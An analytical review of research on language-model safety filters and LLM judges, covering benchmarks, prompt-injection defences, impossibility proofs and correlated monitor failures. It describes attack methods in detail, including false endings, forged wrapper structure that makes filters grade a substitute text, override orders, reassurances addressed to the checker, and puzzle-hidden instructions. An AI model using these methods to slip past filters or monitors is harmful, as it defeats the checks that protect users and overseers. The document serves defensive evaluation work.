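Le and colleagues work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which runs a shared filter for public-service chatbots. They wanted to know whether a small general-purpose model could detect both jailbreaks and prompt injections quickly enough for live use. This approach, using a language model to grade or classify other text, is called LLM-as-judge.

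The wrapper includes the earlier conversation and an instruction for the judge to ignore any fictional or academic framing and look at the underlying request. The judge then fills in a record in a fixed order. It chooses a category and a level of harm, writes a criticism of its own draft, and then gives a verdict and a confidence level.

They tested it on 929 prompts. They picked 770 harmless messages from real chatbot users by hand, making sure to include some that look like attacks. In one, the user tells the bot to ignore earlier prompts and then asks about claiming a taxi fare. The other 159 prompts were attacks that GPT-4o had written and refined automatically against the chatbots. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Le and colleagues published.

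| Filter | Attacks missed, of 159 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 770 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite (in use) | 21 (13%) | 30 (3.9%) | 1.5 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 13 (8%) | 37 (4.8%) | 2.0 |
| gpt-5-mini | 27 (17%) | 15 (1.9%) | 2.7 |
| gpt-5.1 | 34 (21%) | 3 (0.4%) | 4.0 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 17 (11%) | 28 (3.6%) | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 42 (26%) | 15 (1.9%) | 0.5 |
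| PromptGuard, a small classifier | 134 (84%) | 37 (4.8%) | 0.04 |

The general-purpose judges did much better than the small classifier but were far slower. gpt-5.1 had the best F1 score because it hardly ever raised a false alarm, even though it missed more attacks than any other general-purpose judge in the table. Le and colleagues also tested Amazon's filter. Their figures imply that it blocked about 767 of the 770 harmless prompts while missing most of the attacks, which looks more like a fault in the test than a fair measure of the product.

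The wrapper scored higher than OpenAI's ready-made one on every model tested. The paper attributes this to the written steps before the verdict, which is plausible, but the two wrappers also contain different policies, which could also explain the gap. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning as well lowered the F1 score in every case.

Le and colleagues then combined judges into what they call a mixture of models. The judges run in parallel, and the software blocks the prompt if the weighted average of their scores exceeds a threshold. They chose the weights and threshold on four fifths of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this five times. The best single judge, gpt-5.1, reached an F1 of 0.880. The best mixture combined gpt-5.1 with gpt-5-mini and claude-haiku-4.5 and reached 0.901.

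Most mixtures, including all five with four judges, did worse than the best smaller combination within them. Some of the reported gains, at 0.002 or 0.003, are smaller than the effect of catching one more attack. The best trio also has to wait for its slowest judge, which takes almost six seconds. For a live chatbot, the extra judges hardly seem worth the delay.

A fixed test set like this one measures how often a filter errs on particular prompts with a particular share of attacks. Attacks made up 17% of GovTech's set, and 98% of gpt-5.1's blocks were right. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 2% of its blocks would be right. For the model GovTech uses, the share of correct blocks would fall from 82% to about 0.2%. Both estimates are probably too low for real traffic, since the harmless prompts in the test were deliberately difficult.

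The sample is also small. Three false alarms in 770 are consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 1.1%, or roughly 800 to 11,000 wrongly blocked prompts per million.

The results also depend on the labels. One published example of an attack asks how to organise a community movement against a government policy. A filter that lets it through is marked as missing an attack, though many people would call the question harmless. On OpenAI's benchmark, gpt-4.1's near-perfect score may partly reflect how easily it can recognise its own writing, because it wrote the harmless conversations by expanding single prompts.

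In the GovTech test, GPT-4o refined its attacks against the chatbots without involving the judges. The 13% miss rate therefore applies to attacks designed to mislead the chatbots, and is weak evidence of how often the filter would miss adaptive attacks designed to mislead it as well.

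## Why the filter looks robust when the payload sits inside a larger text

The filter that GovTech uses caught 138 of 159 attacks with only a written prompt and a small general-purpose model. Results like this fit the common intuition that such a filter is hard to fool, because the customer's instruction has to work on both the filter and the target. When it reaches the filter, it sits inside a question that someone else wrote and the customer can't see. Seven arguments support this intuition, and most of them are sound if the attacker has never thought about the filter.

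### The wrapper presents the payload as something to judge

A wrapper changes the model's task by presenting the payload as a text to assess, so the natural continuation is an assessment.

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether a model is screening a prompt or answering it. The 2022 evaluator's two designers wrote this follow-up with two others. They took 159 harmful requests, made 5,000 randomly garbled copies of each, and gave all 795,000 to a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which gave harmful answers to 26,946. They then drew 1,000 of those successful prompts at random and showed them to the same model, this time wrapped in a question about whether the text was dangerous or an attempt at trickery. As a filter, the model blocked 998 of the 1,000, along with one of 250 ordinary prompts.

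The change of job is probably not the only reason the filter did well. The filter judged each prompt 25 times, and the software added two points for each vote to block and subtracted one for each vote to pass, so nine votes to block were enough to block a prompt. The garbled spelling may also have helped, since the filter missed two of the 159 original requests, a higher rate than for the garbled ones. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that the garbling itself looks suspicious.

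Still, the wrapper clearly changes how the model treats the text. The effect is only a tendency, because the wrapper and the payload reach the filter as one stream of tokens, and later words can change how the model understands earlier ones. Readers of Aligned AI's 2022 post saw this when they put a symbol at the start of every line of the suspect prompt to make it read as a quotation. This stopped two commenters' attacks, but both then reported new versions that got through.

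### The attacker wrote the payload for a different model

Payloads often depend on the target's role, its tools or the conversation so far, and the filter has none of these. For example, a filter with no refund tool can't carry out an order to issue a refund. Even if it tried to obey, it would probably write something other than a verdict, and software that blocks unreadable verdicts would still stop the email.

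Aligned AI's own tests in 2022 were all of this kind. Besides the requests about burglary, tax fraud and drugs, the team tried to get plans for a rogue AI past the evaluator. One prompt was written as if by a more advanced AI that needed the plans for safety research, and the evaluator rejected it, though mostly for poor reasons. Another was a script in which one character secretly meant harm. The evaluator rejected that script and a second version with a friendly character who still had a secret plan. It accepted a third version with the secrecy removed, which does look harmless, so its decisions seem to have followed the content fairly closely.

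None of those prompts addressed the evaluator. The designers seem to have known how much this mattered, since they estimated a 95% chance that somebody would break the exact design within a week. They also gave a 70% chance that variants would be useful for AI short of superintelligence, and 40% for superintelligent AI. These estimates are compatible if one expects people to break each version and designers to repair it, but each repaired version then needs its own test.

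This protection can fail quickly. Misleading both the evaluator and the model behind it is harder than misleading one model, but a few hobbyists nearly managed it in a comment thread. Some early attacks persuaded the evaluator to say yes, but the same text produced nothing dangerous when somebody passed it to ChatGPT, so the verdict was arguably right. Another commenter then wrote a text that passed the evaluator and led a raw GPT model to write something harmful, though the attacker couldn't choose the subject. The next version was meant to give the attacker that choice, and was posted with a sample of harmful output.

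### The defender has the last word

Most wrappers end with the developer's question, and the best evidence that this helps comes from tests on targets.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents carry out banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. With no defence, 54.5% of attacks on an agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded. Repeating the user's request after the retrieved data cut this to 29.9%, while putting markers around the data cut it only to 51.5%.

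Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared two written precautions for Gemini 2.0 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. One described injection attacks, with examples, and came before the untrusted data. The other was a warning placed after the data. The warning worked far better, and they think this was because of its position. But it also told the model not to reveal private information, which was what the attacks were trying to obtain, so the AgentDojo comparison is a cleaner test of position.

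When the DeepMind team let an automated attack adapt to the warning, the attack succeeded in 10.8% of cases, compared with 100% for the same kind of attack with no defence. Ending the prompt with the developer's own text is therefore worthwhile, and it takes almost no effort. It doesn't stop every attack, because an attacker can expect a closing question and write a payload that prepares an answer to it.

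### The attacker cannot see the wrapper

A customer who doesn't know the wrapper has to guess what the filter screens for and how it answers. "Yes" means pass in some wrappers and block in others, so a customer who asks for the wrong word might get an honest email blocked.

However, the wrapper is often easy to guess. Meta publishes the format for Llama Guard, NVIDIA publishes its sample prompts, and many developers probably change them very little. The attacker doesn't always need the details, either. The sentence in the customer's email, written to assure any checking model that the email is harmless, would fit almost any wrapper.

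An attacker who can make repeated attempts can also learn from the results. The DeepMind team's threat model includes an attacker who sees only the model's final output. The team's most efficient automated search usually needed at most a few thousand queries to find a payload that worked nearly every time on an undefended Gemini 2.0, and the team put the cost of a highly successful payload at under $10. A reader of the 2022 post suggested that someone might also learn about a moderation model from which prompts it rejects and how quickly.

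The shop reveals less than a public chatbot does, because a customer learns only whether a refund arrives. The staff would also notice thousands of strange emails about one parcel. But the customer could build a copy of the shop's system from a common model and a guessed wrapper, test attacks on it, and send the shop only the best one. Keeping the wrapper secret makes attacks harder, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to prevent them. A random string that changes with every request is a better secret, because earlier attempts don't reveal the next string.

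### Judging a text is easier than resisting it

The shop's assistant has to get the order number, the complaint and the tone from the email while ignoring the instructions in the same text. The filter only has to detect that the email contains an instruction.

PromptArmor is the strongest evidence that this difference matters. Each time the agent retrieves data, the software sends it to a second, general-purpose model to check for an injected prompt. If the model finds one, it must also copy out the injected part. The software then deletes the matching passage, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and the agent continues with the rest. Shi, Zhu and their co-authors tested four models in this role on 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

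| Model checking the data | Clean data flagged | Injected data missed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

The GPT-4.1 row is important because the agent also ran on GPT-4.1. The same model followed over half of the attacks as an agent but caught almost all of the injected text as a filter. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this. When Shi, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginnings of AgentDojo's texts, it closely reproduced the rest for only 3.5% of them.

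Deleting the payload instead of blocking the whole text also helps the user. With o4-mini as the checker, the agent completed 76% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 64% with no defence. The shop could still answer a customer's question about a parcel even if somebody had added an instruction below it.

The attacks, though, used four standard wordings, all of which openly told the agent to abandon its task and do something else. Such injections are among the easiest to recognise, much easier than one worded as a customer's polite request for a refund.

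### What a weaker filter cannot guarantee

There is also a mathematical limit to how much easier judging a prompt can be than resisting it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some target models, no filter that runs much faster than the target can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They published a conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, in 2026.

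The theorem makes four assumptions about the filter and its job:

- The filter has much less computing time than the target.
- Its designers can send the target test prompts, but the filter has no access to the target's internal weights when it is in use.
- The filter has to let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could simply block everything.
- Innocent prompts vary a great deal.

It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve quickly, however many computers they use. The standard example asks for

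r<sup>2<sup>t</sup></sup> mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. A solver has to start with r and square it t times, one squaring after another. The puzzle's maker knows p and q, and can use them to replace the enormous exponent 2<sup>t</sup> with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). That gives the same answer in far fewer steps.

The proof then works as follows:

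1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits to anybody who hasn't time to solve the puzzle.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices as it goes. The attacker feeds it these bits in place of random ones, and it produces a prompt that reads like any other innocent prompt.
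3. The target works back from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A fast filter could tell this prompt from an innocent one only by finding a pattern in the puzzle without solving it, which the assumption rules out. It therefore treats both kinds of prompt alike, and since it must pass the innocent ones, it also passes the harmful ones.

This means that no filter much weaker than its target can be safe for every possible target. But Ball and colleagues designed the target in the proof to look for hidden puzzles and obey them, and they accept that this may seem contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. The 2025 version also has two results that cover much stronger filters, but these require the target either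 to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker can use.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports Gluch's view that the result clearly shows no one can make a model safe from outside without understanding how it works inside. The input-filter theorem is narrower than that headline. It leaves open whether a filter would work if it had as much computing time as the target or could inspect the target's internals. It also gives no miss rate for any actual filter.

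The 2026 version adds a small experiment that ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them, and ShieldGemma, a smaller model, let through 79%. These are poor results, but they don't really test the theorem, because the prompts contained no puzzles and two of the three targets were smaller than Llama Guard 2.

PromptArmor's results don't conflict with the theorem either. GPT-4.1 was both the filter and the target, so the filter wasn't the weaker model, and the payloads were in plain English. The shop's customer also writes in plain English. The main danger there is that the filter parses the reassuring sentence easily and accepts it as true, and extra computing time may not prevent that.

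### Two models have to fail at once

For the customer's trick to work, the filter has to pass the email and the target has to obey it. Suppose the target obeys 10% of payloads and the filter misses 5%. If these failures are independent, then out of 1,000 payloads the target would obey 100 and the filter would miss five of those, for a success rate of 0.5%.

But the filter might miss half of the 100 payloads that the target obeys and catch all the others. Then 50 payloads succeed, or 5%. A test of the filter alone would show a 5% miss rate in both cases, even though ten times as many payloads succeed in this one.

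Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two defences that see the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With rates of 10% and 5%, the bad case has a correlation of about 0.69, the highest these rates allow. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the success rate from 0.5% to about 1.2%.

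In the garbled-prompt experiment, the filter missed only 0.2% of the prompts that had already beaten the target, even though the same model served as both filter and target. Armstrong and colleagues think this is because the prompt must be clear enough for the target to understand but obscure enough for the filter to miss. That is a good argument where the attacker relies on obscurity, but it doesn't cover the customer's email, which can carry a clear instruction for the assistant and a separate, equally clear sentence for the filter. In October 2025, the security company HiddenLayer reported that an attacker could mislead a judge and the model it was based on together.

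Two language models may also make the same mistakes when no attack targets both. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that approve or block an AI agent's proposed actions. All 560 actions in the test should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
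| Pattern-matching rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first one missed. A set of fixed rules caught almost nine tenths of what a judge missed, although the rules were worse on their own. If the shop's filter and target were as correlated as the two judges (about 0.43), 3.3% of payloads in the example above would succeed.

Some of the overlap between judges comes from actions that are hard for any model to assess. Yang's estimates of that share run from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so the cause of the rest is uncertain. The rules did well, but on a set of actions from an area they weren't written for, they missed 53%. An attacker who knew the rules could also write something that none of them matched.

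Using two vendors may not fix the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a difference in brand is weak evidence that two models are independent, since vendors train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base models. Only testing the models together can settle the question. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a set of seven safeguards, more attacks succeeded than measurements of each safeguard alone had predicted, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The set also refused 83% of harmless requests in their test, compared with a predicted 60%.

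### Better models make better filters

Aligned AI's designers were already counting on better models in 2022. Shi, Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that PromptArmor improves whenever a developer swaps in a better model, and their results mostly support this.

Of three sizes of the open model Qwen3, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean data. With reasoning turned on, it missed 76% of injected data instead. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 27%, or 16% with reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter version made hardly any errors of either kind.

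Part of the improvement may come from newer models recognizing the term "prompt injection". GPT-3.5 didn't, and with the ordinary wrapper it missed 60% of injected data. Adding a definition cut the miss rate to 16% but raised the false alarm rate from 0.06% to 11%. Newer models needed no definition. Size doesn't always matter, since Llama 3 8B blocked garbled jailbreaks about as well as the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

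However, a filter that is better at recognising other people's instructions isn't necessarily better at ignoring instructions addressed to it. Shi, Lin and colleagues found that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. The evidence on recent models is more encouraging. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that three leading closed models ignored planted notes in all but one case, while small models obeyed them. But monitors that read the same forged source still failed together.

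Goel and colleagues, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, also found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A better filter would then miss fewer payloads overall, but the target might obey a larger share of the ones that get through. If the shop upgrades its assistant but keeps a filter that uses little compute, the gap in computing power on which the filtering theorem depends gets wider.

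One reader of the 2022 post noticed a problem specific to that wrapper. A more faithful imitation of Eliezer Yudkowsky might reject every prompt because it considered none safe to send to a superintelligence.

### Why fixed test sets flatter a filter

Developers usually test a filter on previously collected attacks. The people who wrote those attacks were targeting a different model and never saw the wrapper, so two of the arguments above necessarily hold for the test set. Collectors also tend to keep the prompts that beat an undefended model, as in the garbled-prompt experiment, and nobody has selected them to beat the filter. The resulting miss rate is probably a fair estimate only for attackers who copy old prompts from the internet.

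The DeepMind team's work on Gemini shows how large the difference can be, though it concerns a target with no filter in front of it. Of 1,799 prompts with payloads that an automated search had tuned against Gemini 2.0, 92% succeeded on that model, but only 18% worked on Gemini 2.5, which the team had trained to resist such attacks. The team then ran the searches again, directly against Gemini 2.5. An attack using natural language succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario and 53.6% in another, while a search that used random-looking text did badly in both. The team writes that without the new attacks it would have overestimated how robust the model was.

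Alotaibi and Ahmed found equally sharp differences between kinds of attack. One safeguard, which looks for improbable text, blocked every prompt that ended in a particular string of odd characters but none of 100 fluent prompts. A guard model cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74% to 3%, but a second attack, with a thirtieth of the budget, succeeded 19% of the time. Good results against one adaptive attack may therefore be weak evidence that a defence will stop the next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past existing defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

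PromptArmor has passed an adaptive test in which Shi, Zhu and colleagues ran an automated search that kept rewriting attacks based on which ones worked. The best attacks it found succeeded 70.5% of the time against the undefended agent, and 0.3% of the time when PromptArmor was in place during the search.

This is encouraging, but the search may have done badly. The attacks it found with PromptArmor in place worked only 37% of the time when the researchers removed the defence, so they were much weaker than the ones it had found before. A search that almost never succeeds gets little feedback for improving its attacks. The DeepMind team saw something similar in eight of 24 combinations of attack and defence, where the adapted attack did worse than the old one. They suspect that some defences disrupt the search but would not stop a better attack. A careful test should therefore include old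 attacks, adapted attacks and, ideally, people who know the wrapper and have time to think.

Testing cannot prove that a filter will stop every attack. NIST's June 2026 announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, describes a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It doesn't show how to find the prompts that get through, or how rare they are. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails regularly and preparing for attacks that succeed, with the aim of making new attacks too expensive for attackers.

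A sensible start for the shop would be to give the wrapper to a few colleagues and offer a prize to anyone whose email gets an undeserved refund. The developer should repeat the exercise whenever the wrapper, the filter or the target changes.

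## How text under review changes the verdict

To win that prize, a colleague must write an email that gets past the filter and still asks the assistant for the refund. This is possible because the filter receives the wrapper and the email through the same channel. It has to infer which words are the developer's and which are the customer's, largely from their content and tone.

### One channel for wrapper and payload

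A parameterised query keeps the command and the data apart, so a database engine never has to infer which is which. One reader of Aligned AI's 2022 post compared the prompt evaluator with SQL injection and two other famous security flaws, all caused by giving partly unsafe text to a complicated interpreter. The reader thought the scheme was doomed without a syntax for instructions that attackers couldn't easily get round.

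Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, explain why a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The word "approve" gets the same vector whether the developer or a user wrote it, so the vector doesn't record the author. An attacker can also use most of the developer's words. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages, using the vocabularies of three models, and found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages.

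As the vectors pass through the model's layers, they pick up information from the tokens around them, so the developer's words and the customer's can drift apart. Suppose somebody sees one of these later vectors and has to guess who wrote the token. If both authors are equally likely, even the best possible guesser will be wrong with probability

½ (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two authors' vectors. It is 0 if both authors produce the same vectors equally often, and 1 if they have no vectors in common. At a TV of 0.9, the guesser is wrong 5% of the time.

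Pant and colleagues used a different measure of distance on Llama 3.1 8B. System prompts and user messages started fairly close together (0.61), moved apart by the eighth layer (0.91) and were somewhat closer again by the last layer measured (0.76). But the two sets of text differ in subject and style as well as author, so an attacker who writes like a developer would probably produce text closer to system prompts than these averages suggest.

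Their main theorem concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, and a filter's verdict is a decision of this kind. They ask for a guarantee that two texts with the same meaning will always get the same decision, whatever form the text takes. The argument against any such guarantee has three steps:

1. The untrusted text feeds into the computation that produces the decision.
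2. The model can't perfectly recover who wrote what.
3. People can write the same meaning in endlessly many ways, and training covers only a finite number of them.

Training therefore can't guarantee the same decision for every version. This doesn't show that a particular rewording will change a verdict, or how often one will. Even that guarantee wouldn't be quite what the shop needs, because a filter that accepted the customer's reassuring sentence in every phrasing would satisfy it. In a small test, Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two models. Both models refused every time, and only the length, framing and wording of their replies changed.

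Pant and colleagues don't conclude that defences are pointless. They compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, a flaw that exists because computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers learned to send data that the computer would run as a program. Containing it took roughly three decades and several layers of protection, including hardware that won't run code from memory set aside for data. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which something other than the model makes the decision.

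Injected instructions are harder to guard against in a filter than in the target model. An assistant could in principle ignore every instruction in an email and still summarise it well. The filter's verdict, however, has to depend on the email, so a developer can't protect the filter by cutting off the email's influence. The email should count only as evidence about itself, which is much harder to enforce.

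### Sounding like somebody else

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposes a score for how well a model keeps the two apart. A tester puts the same short text in the part of the input meant for instructions and in the part meant for data, and the score measures how differently the model behaves in each case. A model that joins the two parts end to end would score badly. According to Pant and colleagues, none of the models in that study scored well, and neither rewording the prompt nor fine-tuning helped much.

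Ye and colleagues looked inside the models to find out why. They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside the tags for each of five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its reply. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tags surrounded a word. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

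In a short conversation about gardening, the classifier scored the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning when it had the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% inside tags that marked it as the user's words. Style had almost the same internal effect as the tags, and when the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. The same pattern appeared in 200 real conversations and four models. Text written in a user's style but placed inside tool tags still scored 76–88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output.

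Even a plain statement of who was speaking had an effect. Ye and colleagues planted one command in web pages, using 212 framings, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. They ranked the framings by how user-like the command looked in the model's internal representations. Only 24% of all the framings attributed the command to the user, but every framing in the top 5% did. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed the command 2% of the time in the least user-like group and 70% of the time in the most user-like group.

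A model can also resist an injection because the attack is familiar, without registering where the text came from. Ye and colleagues think most current resistance works this way. That would explain why models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail against people who keep trying new wordings.

The four models were general-purpose, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues didn't test them as filters. But OpenAI fine-tuned one of them, gpt-oss-20b, to make the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, so that filter may well share the weakness. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral also get fewer cues than these models did, because no role tags separate the suspect text from the categories or questions for judging it.

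### Five questions a filter can get wrong

To reach the right verdict for the right reason, a filter must correctly identify where the text under review ends, whose instructions count, what situation it is in, which text it is grading, and how the receiving software will interpret its answer. The replies to Aligned AI's post include an early attempt to mislead a filter on each of these five points.

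The first attempt to fool the evaluator used a false ending. The prompt under review appeared to stop partway through, and the text after that point imitated the rest of the wrapper around it, followed by a favourable answer from the evaluator. The evaluator continued the pattern and answered yes.

An order to disregard earlier instructions is probably the attack most people think of first, and it works only if the filter is wrong about whose instructions to follow. When a reader told the evaluator to ignore its instructions and approve the prompt, it rejected the prompt as manipulation. It also repeatedly rejected a prompt that asked not to be blocked, and on one run it gave that request as a reason for suspicion.

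False claims about the situation worked better. One reader presented the exchange as a test of the system. Another told the evaluator that its first judgement was always wrong, and the evaluator then reversed its verdict and allowed a poem about burglary. Texts like these don't replace the developer's instructions, but they change what following them seems to require.

After people began marking every line of the suspect prompt as a quotation, one attacker responded by making the prompt appear to start later than it did. Its opening lines then looked like part of the evaluator's instructions, and only a short request at the end, about stealing a car, looked like the prompt. The evaluator approved the request, mostly for reasons the attacker had supplied.

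Screening can also fail when the software misreads a correct verdict. One reader got a reply that contained a "yes" although it clearly rejected the prompt, and pointed out that a program looking only for "yes" or "no" would let the prompt through. In this case, a fixed output format would help more than a better model.

The shop's customer relies on the second mistake by assuring any checking model that the email is harmless. This assurance works only if the model gives the customer's opinion of the email the same weight as the developer's.

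### Plain instructions and imitated structure

People mainly post the attempts that work, so you can't tell from a comment thread which of these mistakes matters most. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) compared two of them on five purpose-built filters. Some payloads gave the filter a plain instruction. Others imitated the structure of the filter's input, so that it might grade a harmless text supplied by the attacker instead of the harmful request. The request stayed in place and readable, so the target model would have received it in full.

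Kanwat started with 600 harmful requests for each filter, or 200 for gpt-oss-safeguard, which ran on a paid service. The percentages below are based only on the requests that the filter blocked when they were unaltered.

| Filter | Blocked with nothing added | Passed with the best plain instruction | Passed with a preset imitation | Passed with the best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (3B) | 300 of 600 | 7.0% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
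| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 374 of 600 | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 168 of 600 | 20.2% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 536 of 600 | 0.7% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 113 of 200 | 6.2% | 71.7% | 100% |

The last column makes the attack look more effective than it is, because Kanwat ran 52 variants and picked the best one for each filter after seeing the results. The preset imitation is a fairer guide because Kanwat fixed it before the test, although the Qwen3Guard version had been revised using separate data. The plain instructions had fewer chances to succeed, since they came in only three forms and Kanwat didn't search for better wording. Even so, the preset imitation and the plain instructions differ by over 50 percentage points on every filter, which is probably too much for the fewer attempts to explain.

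Changing the substitute text gives the best evidence that a filter graded the wrong text. Kanwat tested Shieldstral on 150 requests combined with 40 substitutes. When the filter rated the substitute as clearly safe on its own, the request got through 98% of the time. When it rated the substitute as clearly harmful, no request got through. In a test with 30 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard passed 93% with a harmless substitute and none with a harmful one. If the attacker had persuaded the filters to say "safe", it shouldn't have mattered much whether the substitute was harmful.

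Shieldstral wasn't a perfect switch, however. Substitutes with middling scores often failed, apparently because some of the original request still affected the verdict.

The explanation is less complete for the other filters. ShieldGemma passed 84% of requests with a harmful substitute and 83% with a harmless one, so the added text must have misled it in some other way. Llama Guard 3 passed 41% of requests when Kanwat added harmless text that imitated nothing. This resembles the drift towards "safe" that She and colleagues saw when they added Wikipedia passages. Qwen3Guard was the hardest to mislead, and only eight of the 52 variants got more than half of its blocked requests through. Kanwat looked for the mechanism inside Shieldstral but did not find it, so the evidence comes only from the filters' behaviour.

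The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is the most worrying for anyone designing a wrapper, because the payload could make the filter apply the policy to the wrong text even when the policy was in a separate system message. On Shieldstral, a warning in the policy about injected instructions made no difference, which makes sense if the filter wasn't following any. Keeping the filter's question secret didn't help much either, since in an exploratory run an attacker who had to guess the question did as well as one who knew it.

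The shop's customer used one of the weaker attacks. In a separate test on gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4, merely asserting that the content was safe got none of the 59 blocked requests through, while imitation got them all through.

Kanwat tested short English requests for harmful content from public test sets, but didn't test injected instructions in emails or tool results, or check whether a target would have complied with the requests that got through. Four of the five main filters have 3 billion parameters or fewer, so a large general-purpose model might do better. The filters also missed a lot without any attack. ShieldGemma blocked only 168 of its 600 requests, and the preset imitation would have reduced that to about 44. Kanwat told the makers of all five filters about the attack in October 2026, and none had replied by the time the paper came out.

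### Evidence from other LLM judges

A filter is one kind of LLM judge, and researchers have been attacking other kinds for longer, especially models that grade answers or choose the better of two. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, selecting 45 of 863 publications. Nine of the 45 study attacks on judges or attacks that use them, so the evidence is thinner than a reader might expect from such a large search.

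Plain instructions did much better against these judges than against Kanwat's filters. In a study by Maloyan and Namiot, described in the survey, a simple order to override the judge's instructions worked better on every model tested than one of the more elaborate attacks. Average success across the attacks was 50–68% on open models and 27–44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) distinguishes instructive attacks, which give the judge a command, from content attacks, which shift the verdict through the material itself. An automated search that kept adapting its attacks reached a 73.8% success rate against Gemma 3 4B, a small open model.

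The difference may come from training. Developers train a general-purpose model to follow instructions in the text it is given, and a purpose-built filter to return a label regardless of those instructions. Results from two models in the same family fit this explanation. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gpt-oss-120b graded flawed work, and a payload telling it to ignore its earlier context raised the grade in 99.7% of cases. After a correction for changes in the quality of the work, the average rise was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, trained as a filter, passed only 6% of requests with Kanwat's plain instructions. The tasks and payloads differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But if the shop uses a general-purpose model as its filter, the customer's sentence may be more dangerous than Kanwat's results imply. The newest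 closed models may be safer, since those that Zanolini tested ignored planted notes almost every time.

Li and colleagues tested 13 judge models against 15 kinds of attack and varied the judge's prompt template, which serves the same purpose as a filter's wrapper. Al Masoud and colleagues cite this benchmark as finding that the template alone can change robustness by up to 40 percentage points. That figure apparently comes from an earlier version, because the current one contains larger differences. In one experiment, judges compared a good translation with a deliberately poor one that contained a false-ending attack. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the good translation.

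| Judge model | Short template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% |

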